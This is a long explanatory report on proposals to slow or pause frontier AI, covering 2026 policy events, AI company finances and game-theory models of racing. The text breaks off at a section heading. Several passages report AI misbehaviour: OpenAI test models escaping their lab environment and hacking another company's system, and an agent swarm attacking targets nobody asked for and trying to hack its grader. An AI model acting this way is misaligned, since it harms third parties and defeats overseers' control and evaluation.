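# Can AI development be slowed against its economic incentives, and should public deliberation come before irreversible steps?

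## What do people mean by halting or slowing AI, and who is asking for it?

Slowing or halting artificial intelligence (AI) means limiting, temporarily or permanently, how fast developers build more capable AI systems. The proposals apply to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability at the time, and not to the AI in a spam filter or a route planner. Only a few companies build frontier models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. Chinese developers are somewhat behind.

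People who want a slowdown mostly fear that humans will lose control of such systems, or that someone will use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons before anyone has working defences. Opponents argue that a slowdown cannot happen, because companies, investors and governments gain too much from continuing, or that it should not happen, because it would delay medical cures and economic growth or hand the lead to China. Many people hold both views, and some of those most afraid of the technology also think a slowdown cannot happen.

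### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a huge set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds it enormous quantities of text, computer code and images. The model predicts what comes next, and an automatic procedure corrects the numbers slightly after each miss. Pretraining takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Later the developer sets the model tasks, grades its attempts and adjusts the numbers again so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The developer then tests the model and releases it to the public, but can use a finished model for its own research well before outsiders see it.

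Developing AI requires compute (the processing power used to train or run models), algorithms, data and skilled staff. A slowdown would affect these inputs very unevenly.

Compute is the easiest input to control, since chips and data centres are physical objects that inspectors can count. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York targeted compute with a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres. Sanders's office presented the bill as a pause on AI development itself in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Algorithms are harder to limit. Researchers keep finding methods that give the same capability for less compute (algorithmic progress), so a cap on chips would slow the growth of capability without ending it. Data hardly figures in the main proposals.

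The role of staff is changing fastest, because AI systems now do some of the researchers' work. If they come to do much of the work of building their own more capable successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, progress will depend much less on how many good people a company can hire. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI, in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. For this reason, several of the newer proposals cover what a company may do with a finished model as well as how it trains one.

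### From preparing to slow down to a permanent ban

From mildest to strongest, the main proposals are these:

1. Preparing the means to slow. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, without asking anybody to slow down yet.
2. Pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work and oversight can keep up, while training goes on. The best-known version comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
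3. A pause, which is a stop with a set length or a stated condition for resuming. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for at least six months.
4. A halt, which has no fixed end. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 want a prohibition that lasts until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports building it.
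5. A permanent ban. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill for one in September 2026.

A pause that lasts until some condition holds amounts to a halt if nobody can ever meet that condition.

The proposals also differ in scope. The 2023 signatories wanted to briefly pause all training above a certain level, whereas Sanders and Casar want to ban one kind of system permanently and eventually let developers go on building the rest. How much their ban would stop depends on how it defines superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar. It covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers could easily modify to do so, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the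 disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first criterion might already cover existing models. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI of roughly human breadth.

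The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying such systems. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes passage somewhat more likely, though President Donald Trump, who opposes a slowdown, can still veto the bill. Its supporters include a researcher in OpenAI's safety group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, who both endorsed it by name.

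### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

The idea of a pause first drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It came out on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available to the public. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but not to stop AI development in general. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly.

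The signatories also proposed what to do during the six months. Labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Developers would meanwhile help governments set up regulators, track large pools of compute and settle who is liable when AI causes harm. But the signatories did not explain how anyone would verify a pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out that month.

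More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, one of the most famous signatories, launched his own AI company, xAI, within four months. Everyday products now exceed the letter's threshold of "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, has over 134,000 signatures.

Opinion inside the AI companies shifted toward a slowdown in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system. The employees' statement came out a week later. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast the same day that "we may have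 to pace the rate of AI development".

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Dario Amodei is the most prominent convert to slowing AI. In January 2026, he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies held back. On 12 September, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. This was just days after an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

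Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that, by his account, AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, and this could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might take over much of the internet's infrastructure with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident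 is evidence of the misbehaviour, but the damage figure is his own forecast, and how soon agents will be that capable is a guess.

In 2023 he saw no point in a pause because, he explains, nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were hardly capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment (how far a model's behaviour follows human intentions) was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models show the failures that researchers need to study. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability, alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

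This argument is plausible for laboratory research but weaker as a judgment on the 2023 letter, because much of what the signatories wanted to do during the six-month pause didn't require studying an advanced model. Legislators can set up a regulator, a register of large computing clusters or a liability rule while models are still weak, and governments that had done so in 2023 would have had those tools in the summer of 2026. Amodei could fairly answer that rules written around GPT-4 might have addressed the wrong dangers.

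He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but would take adequate time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes one form this could take, in which a developer whose model reaches a defined level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it. The plan has three steps.

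- Each company gives embedded evaluators, outside examiners with ongoing, employee-like access, the means to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, partly because of antitrust law.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would begin with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

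Altman said publicly that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace the frontier.

### What six companies signed at the White House

The Trump administration responded on 29 September 2026 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

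Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the "four layers of controls and audits" that the signatories promised. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and will make sure that its models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, as will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee will receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Republic World, in *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, quotes the signatories as acknowledging that it may make sense, over time, to turn these steps into law.

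Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, and Business Standard notes that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could honour all four layers while training larger models as fast as it can buy chips. That suits Trump, who rejects calls for a slowdown because he says the United States must keep its lead over China. The outside audit resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, but the accord doesn't promise auditors the continuous access he wants evaluators to have. Amodei signed, and told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

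### Can it be done, should it be done, and who decides?

Two companies went further on 30 November. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's leaders proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Both moves fell far short of the ban Casar wants on AI too powerful for humans to control. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, in Common Dreams, quotes him renewing his call for that ban in a reply to Amodei that evening.

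Amodei wrote that day that stopping or pausing AI remains "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The benefits and the belief in safety bear on whether a stop is desirable, not on whether it is feasible. The point about authoritarian states makes a stop undesirable only if those states would refuse to stop too, so it depends on a claim about feasibility.

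Whether AI development can be slowed depends on money, rivals and whether anyone can check compliance. Whether it should be slowed is a separate question, which depends on the benefits and harms of waiting. Someone who thinks a pause is wise but impossible has good reason to work on making it possible, while someone who thinks it is possible but unwise does not. Evidence about profits or Chinese laboratories will not settle their disagreement about whether a pause is wise.

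Even if everyone agreed on the other two questions, they could still disagree about who should decide. The 2023 signatories wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Amodei, one of those leaders, agrees that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and he lists time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing. In practice, the decisions of autumn 2026 lay with the heads of a few companies and, at a meeting one afternoon in September, with a president and six executives.

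## How strong is the economic pull towards more capable AI?

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026). It rose to $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which covers the prospectus for the company's public share sale. The third-quarter figure works out at $68 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue is of similar size but has stalled. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports an annual rate of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier.

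Neither company makes much profit from these sales yet. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and OpenAI loses far more.

The companies that build the data centres spend even more. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent) spent $207 billion on chips, buildings and equipment in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and their spending may reach $740 billion in 2026 as a whole. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports these figures, citing the Financial Times. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026) reports that the research firm Capital Economics expects about $800 billion this year and $1 trillion next year.

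Investors are still willing to pay for more capable AI. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering ever. The Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, about 26 times its annualised revenue. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue.

### Why a company can't live on the model it has

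The price of a given level of AI capability falls rapidly once someone has reached it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tracked the lowest cost of getting a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, the cost fell by 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

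Prices fall fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors and better methods drive the price down. They warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The cost of a finished piece of work, which includes failed attempts and human checking, has probably fallen more slowly. But even if prices fell by two-thirds each year, a company that depended on one ageing model would be ruined.

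Cheap open models, which anyone can download, add to the pressure on companies to keep improving their own. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A company that stopped improving its models would therefore struggle to keep its place in the market.

From here the pressure builds in a loop:

1. Customers can leave. In its prospectus Anthropic warned that they might switch to cheaper or open-source models, as The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stalled after the weak debut of GPT-6.2, and its November figure came in nearly 20% below its own outlook.
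2. To keep them, the company needs better models, and so it has to reserve compute years ahead. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI has committed itself to around $750 billion by the end of the decade.
3. Its suppliers borrow to build. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). They owe the interest whether or not anyone trains a better model.
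4. Investors supply the rest, and they are paying for models that do not exist yet. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, calculated before the share sale that a valuation of $965 billion required Anthropic to have revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The market now values the company at nearly twice that.
5. To satisfy those investors, the company must release a better model, and the loop starts again.

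Money already spent should not affect a rational decision, since a company cannot get it back by carrying on. Contracts and debts are different because the payments are still to come. They push a company to earn revenue, but it can do that by running existing models in the same data centres. They push it to train better models only if the existing ones cannot earn enough. Anthropic's existing models almost certainly cannot, since, according to Understanding AI, the company needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments.

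AI companies also pay their employees partly in shares, which gives them a strong reason to want the company to keep growing. Every 1% of Anthropic that its staff own is worth about $17.5 billion at the first-day valuation, or $3.3 million for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. But this incentive doesn't determine their opinions, since many employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

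### How much of US growth comes from AI?

Governments want economic growth, and the Trump administration has used AI's contribution to it as an argument against regulation. Economists disagree about how large that contribution is. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) found estimates of AI's share of US growth in 2025 ranging from zero to 92%.

Most of the disagreement about how much AI spending adds to growth is about imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imported goods, and most of the cost of a data centre is computer equipment that comes largely from Asia. Three Federal Reserve Board economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), made one of the more careful attempts to account for imports in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026),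 they estimated that AI spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, but only 0.14 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after subtracting imports, about a third of the total growth of 2.1%.

The US economy has since sped up, growing at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Investment in information processing equipment rose at a 37.4% pace, according to the first official estimate (Boston 25 News, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Analysts cited in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) calculate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth. Subtracting imports only cancels spending that statisticians have already counted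 as investment, so Kommersant misreads the figure when it concludes that AI investment is holding the US economy back.

Building fewer data centres would therefore reduce US growth by less than the size of the spending implies, because much of the cut would fall on imports. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take only about 0.1 percentage points off growth. Some builders and materials would also move to other projects. The National Memo column *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that the boom is now drawing them away from the rest of the economy.

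The stock market is the bigger worry. Richer Americans have been spending more because their AI shares have risen. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics estimates that this adds about half a percentage point to growth this year. He told CBS News that a 20% fall in the S&P 500, the main US share index, would instead reduce growth by the same amount. That would be a swing of about one percentage point. For a government that fears a slowdown in AI, the greatest risk is therefore a sudden one that surprises investors.

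Investors might lose patience even if AI development isn't slowed. Brown thinks the leading AI companies would need $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s to justify current spending, and that they are very unlikely to earn that much.

### What a six-month delay would cost Anthropic

A rough estimate is possible from the published figures. It requires five assumptions:

- Anthropic releases no more capable model for two quarters but keeps selling the ones it has, while its rivals carry on.
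- Without the delay, its revenue would rise by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did in the third. The two quarters would then bring in $50.1 billion.
- With the delay, revenue stays at $16.96 billion a quarter, or $33.9 billion in all. OpenAI's flat autumn is the nearest precedent.
- Of each dollar of revenue, 44 cents remain after the direct costs of serving customers. This is PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter.
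- Once the delay ends, revenue returns at once to its earlier path.

On these assumptions, Anthropic would lose $16.2 billion of revenue and $7.1 billion of gross profit. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Revenue lost | Gross profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16.2 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Revenue would otherwise have grown 47% a quarter, as in the third | $27.5 billion | $12.1 billion |
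| Customers leave, and revenue falls 20% a quarter | $25.7 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Anthropic stays six months behind its earlier path for another year | $59.4 billion | $26.1 billion |

The profit column may understate the loss. If Anthropic's contracts oblige it to pay for compute it no longer needs, serving fewer customers would save it little, and the loss would be closer to the figure in the revenue column. But the delay would also free Anthropic's training chips, and it could reduce the loss by renting them out or using them to serve customers.

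Anthropic could afford any of these losses. At the end of June, before the share sale, it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments.

Shareholders would probably lose more. Suppose all of Anthropic's future profits arrive six months late and nothing else changes. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year (a conventional rate, used for illustration), the company's value falls by 1 − 1.10^(−0.5), or about 4.7%. On $1.75 trillion that is $81 billion, as much as the company raised in November. OpenAI's recent experience points to a larger effect. It had sought at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. The new valuation is $150 billion lower, though the stall in revenue may not be the only cause.

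Investors did not clearly punish the one real delay so far. Anthropic's shares were 45% above their offer price in the first week of December, just after the company had postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. But the delay was short, and other news was moving the price.

All these figures are for a company that delays alone. If its rivals delayed too, its customers would have nowhere better to go, and it would lose much less.

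### The growth argument

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would eventually hold back everyone's income. Once AI can do most human work, they say, it will drive most economic growth, and stopping it will mean stopping progress in nearly everything else. Supporters of a pause often say that they favour technology and growth in general and make an exception only for AI, but these opponents expect that position to become less and less credible.

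The claim rests on a standard equation for the output of an economy:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is capital's share of income, usually about one third. Doubling both K and L doubles output. Doubling K alone raises it by only about a quarter, because the same workers have to operate twice as many machines. In terms of growth rates, the equation is roughly:

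growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

Suppose that technology improves by 1% a year, capital grows by 3% and labour by 0.5%. Output then grows by about 2.3%. Slow labour growth limits output growth, since people can build machines quickly but cannot expand the workforce as fast. AI that could do any job would remove this limit, because a company could add workers by adding chips. If human and AI labour together grew by 30% a year, output would grow by about 22%, roughly ten times as fast as before. These numbers are only illustrative. Growth could be faster still if AI researchers also sped up the improvement of technology.

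The main objection is that the equation treats all labour as interchangeable. Suppose instead that every product needs all of its tasks done, and that AI instantly does the tasks that now fill 80% of working time. The other 20% still takes as long as before, so output can rise at most fivefold. After that, growth depends on how quickly people get better at the remaining tasks. In *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Goldfarb quotes a version of this objection that goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones expand. The classic example is farming, whose share of the economy shrank as its productivity rose.

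The effect on growth therefore depends on whether AI replaces most labour or practically all of it. If humans must still do even a fifth of the tasks, the gain is large but happens only once. The explosive growth in the equation becomes possible if AI can do every task, at least until land, energy or chip factories run short.

A separate objection is that slow adoption may delay the gains. Soto and colleagues compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the more exposed industries, but it had done so for years, and they saw no clear change in the trend. They point out that many firms use AI only lightly, and that earlier general-purpose technologies took years to raise measured productivity. In an Atlanta Federal Reserve survey of about 750 executives, described in Fortune (2026), executives perceived larger productivity gains than researchers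 could find in data such as company revenue. Economists disagree about how large the eventual gains will be. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes one who finds it hard to see how what current models do could produce very large gains, and another, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who expects massive ones.

### What has happened to programmers' output

Programming is the best place to test these arguments because AI is unusually good at it and programmers adopted AI early. Two studies from 2026 measured output at different stages of the work.

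*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code, which a colleague normally reviews) doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose results MIT Sloan published in September, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

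The two results can both be true if writing code was never the slowest part of making software. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review it, test it and find people who want it. The 30% matters more for economic growth, because customers use releases, not pull requests. The doubling at the single firm may also overstate the real gain, because developers told to double a count can split their work into smaller pieces, and the share of reversed changes would not reveal that.

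The evidence so far favours the bottleneck objection. But the growth argument is about AI that can also do the deciding, reviewing and testing, so this evidence doesn't refute it. Models already do some of this work, and the gap between 180% and 30% may narrow as they do more.

Even if the growth argument is right, it counts much more heavily against a permanent halt than against a pause, because a pause would postpone the extra growth rather than forgo it. If output would otherwise grow by 22% a year, a one-year pause would leave it about 18% lower at each later date than without the pause, for as long as that growth lasted. The loss would be enormous but finite. It would also arise only if AI can replace nearly all human work, in which case a serious mistake would do enormous harm too.

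### Which of these gains would a slowdown remove?

"Economic incentives" can mean the profit from running existing models, the profit from training better ones, or the gain to society as a whole. A slowdown in training would affect each differently.

Companies could keep running their existing models. Anthropic's third-quarter sales exceeded the direct cost of serving its customers by about $7.5 billion, a 44% margin. The company spent more than that on research, training, salaries and other expenses. If it stopped training, it might look more profitable for a while. This would not last, because developers below the frontier could still catch up to whatever level the slowdown allowed, and competition would then push prices down.

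A slowdown would postpone the profit from training better models, and a halt would eliminate it. Most of the leading companies' value depends on this profit, so the threat to it is probably the main reason investors would resist. But much of the profit comes at competitors' expense. When a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic for a slightly better model, Anthropic gains the whole contract and OpenAI loses it, while the customer gains only the difference in quality. Companies therefore have a stronger incentive to race than the benefit to society would justify, even before accounting for the risks.

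A pause on training larger models would reduce society's gains from AI much less than it would reduce the companies' profits, at least at first. Prices could still fall during the pause, which would hurt sellers but help buyers. Most firms have also barely begun to use existing models. The public would lose the benefits of later models, such as faster medical research, for as long as the pause lasted. Other losses would depend on how the pause was designed. A cap on the supply of chips, for example, would also make it more expensive to run existing models and to train robots.

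### Would it be harder to pause later?

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, MichaelDickens (2026) argues that once AI reaches human level, the economic temptation to continue will be far greater and industry lobbyists will fight a pause harder. Some people still prefer to wait until then, on the grounds that AI is not catastrophically dangerous before that point and could by then help with safety research. But AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up research on more capable AI, perhaps more so, because gains in capability are easier to measure. Secret work also becomes much harder to catch if somebody in a garage can do what once took a team of PhDs. And because a pause would certainly reduce a company's profits, while catastrophe is uncertain, the company will be under great pressure to believe that catastrophe is unlikely.

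Figures from 2026 support the first of these points. In September 2025, Anthropic had about 950 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 a year. A year later, it had more than 11,900. Each of these customers now has some reason to object if the improvements stop, and since November, anyone who owns Anthropic shares has had one too.

The economic pull towards more capable AI may not keep growing. If revenue falls short of the $2 trillion that Brown thinks current spending requires, investment will drop and companies may find it cheaper to slow down. But a government facing a stock market slump might just as well try to revive the boom.

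MichaelDickens also gives the main counterargument, that people will turn against AI if it takes their jobs and that this could create enough political will to outweigh the financial incentives. There are early signs of a backlash. CBS News reports that economists and investors expect the Democrats' midterm victories to make data centres slower and more expensive to build.

It would be risky to rely on job losses to create public pressure to slow AI development. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI is affecting younger workers through slower hiring rather than layoffs. People who never got an interview may not know that AI was the reason, and they are harder to organise than factory workers who all lost their jobs on the same day. Voters who lost jobs to AI might also not call for a pause on training, since existing models can already replace some workers and a pause would not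 bring those jobs back. They might prefer taxes on AI companies, wage support or limits on where employers can use AI, none of which would slow the training of the next model by much.

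## Why does no company or country slow down alone?

A company loses much less by delaying if its rivals delay too, so whether slowing down makes sense depends on what it expects them to do. The same is true of the United States and China. Game theorists analyse such choices with payoff tables, in which outcomes a player likes more get higher numbers.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose two players, either companies or countries, must each choose to pace or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are illustrative. Each cell shows what the player choosing the row gets, and the other player faces the same table.

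| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

In this game, a stag hunt, both players like a shared slowdown best, and it is worth 4 to each. Slowing down alone is the worst outcome, worth 0, because the rival takes the lead and the danger remains. Racing is worth 3 if the other player slows down and 2 if the other player also races. If p is the probability that the other player slows down, then slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is therefore better only if p is above 2/3, so two players who both want a shared slowdown will still race if each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other will slow down.

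Now raise the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5.

| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

Each player now does better by racing, whatever the other does, so trust no longer helps. Both race and get 2, although both could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI companies' position in July.

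In a stag hunt, players will slow down if each has good evidence that the other is slowing down. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty that takes more than 1 point from a player who races alone.

Which table applies depends mainly on how likely a lone racer is to cause a disaster that also ruins the racer. Suppose winning the race safely is worth 6, a disaster is worth 0, and q is the probability of disaster. Racing alone is then worth 6(1 − q), which is 3 if q is 50% and 5 if q is about 17%. The game changes at q = 1/3, so two people with identical values can disagree about which game they are in because one thinks disaster is more likely.

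Other facts matter too:

- How long a lead lasts. In an ordinary market competitors catch up quickly, which makes racing alone less attractive. But if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead might grow into a permanent one.
- What pacing alone costs. If it is worth 1 instead of 0 in the first table, the trust required falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A player with a comfortable lead can afford to take more chances on its rivals.
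- Whether the players meet again. Even in the second table, players may cooperate over a series of models if each can catch the other cheating in time to respond.

Cooperation in a stag hunt becomes much harder with more players. Suppose there are six labs with the payoffs of the first table, and a single defector spoils the result for everyone who paced. Pacing is then a lab's better choice only if it believes there is at least a 2/3 chance that all five others will pace. If the others decide independently, it must believe each is about 92% likely to pace, since 0.92 to the fifth power is about 2/3. If each were 80% likely to pace, the chance that all five would do so is only 33%. A law that bound all six would help, because each lab would then need to trust one government to enforce it, rather than trust five competitors to pace on their own.

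### A mathematical model of the race

In the tables a player either paces or races, but real companies can also cut corners a little. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how far they would go. Their assumptions are simple:

- There are n teams, and each has a capability c drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so caution costs speed.
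- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is small, a team can win simply by being reckless.

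If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and with enmity e, winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. As long as teams choose less than full safety, doubling either their number or their enmity halves the safety level.

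Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows all the teams' capabilities. With µ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
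| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually raise the risk. Surprisingly, so does knowing more about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. But when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. And when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own.

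The result about knowledge concerns knowing how capable a rival is, so it doesn't count against the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies. They could report whether a company is being careful, which is what its rivals need to know in a stag hunt, without publishing its progress. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

The model leaves out a lot by assuming that there is one race with one finish, that every team dislikes every other equally, and that nobody can make a binding agreement. The last assumption matters most here, because the model shows where competition leads without coordination, and the authors suggest agreements as a way to avoid that outcome.

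### Two races, one inside the other

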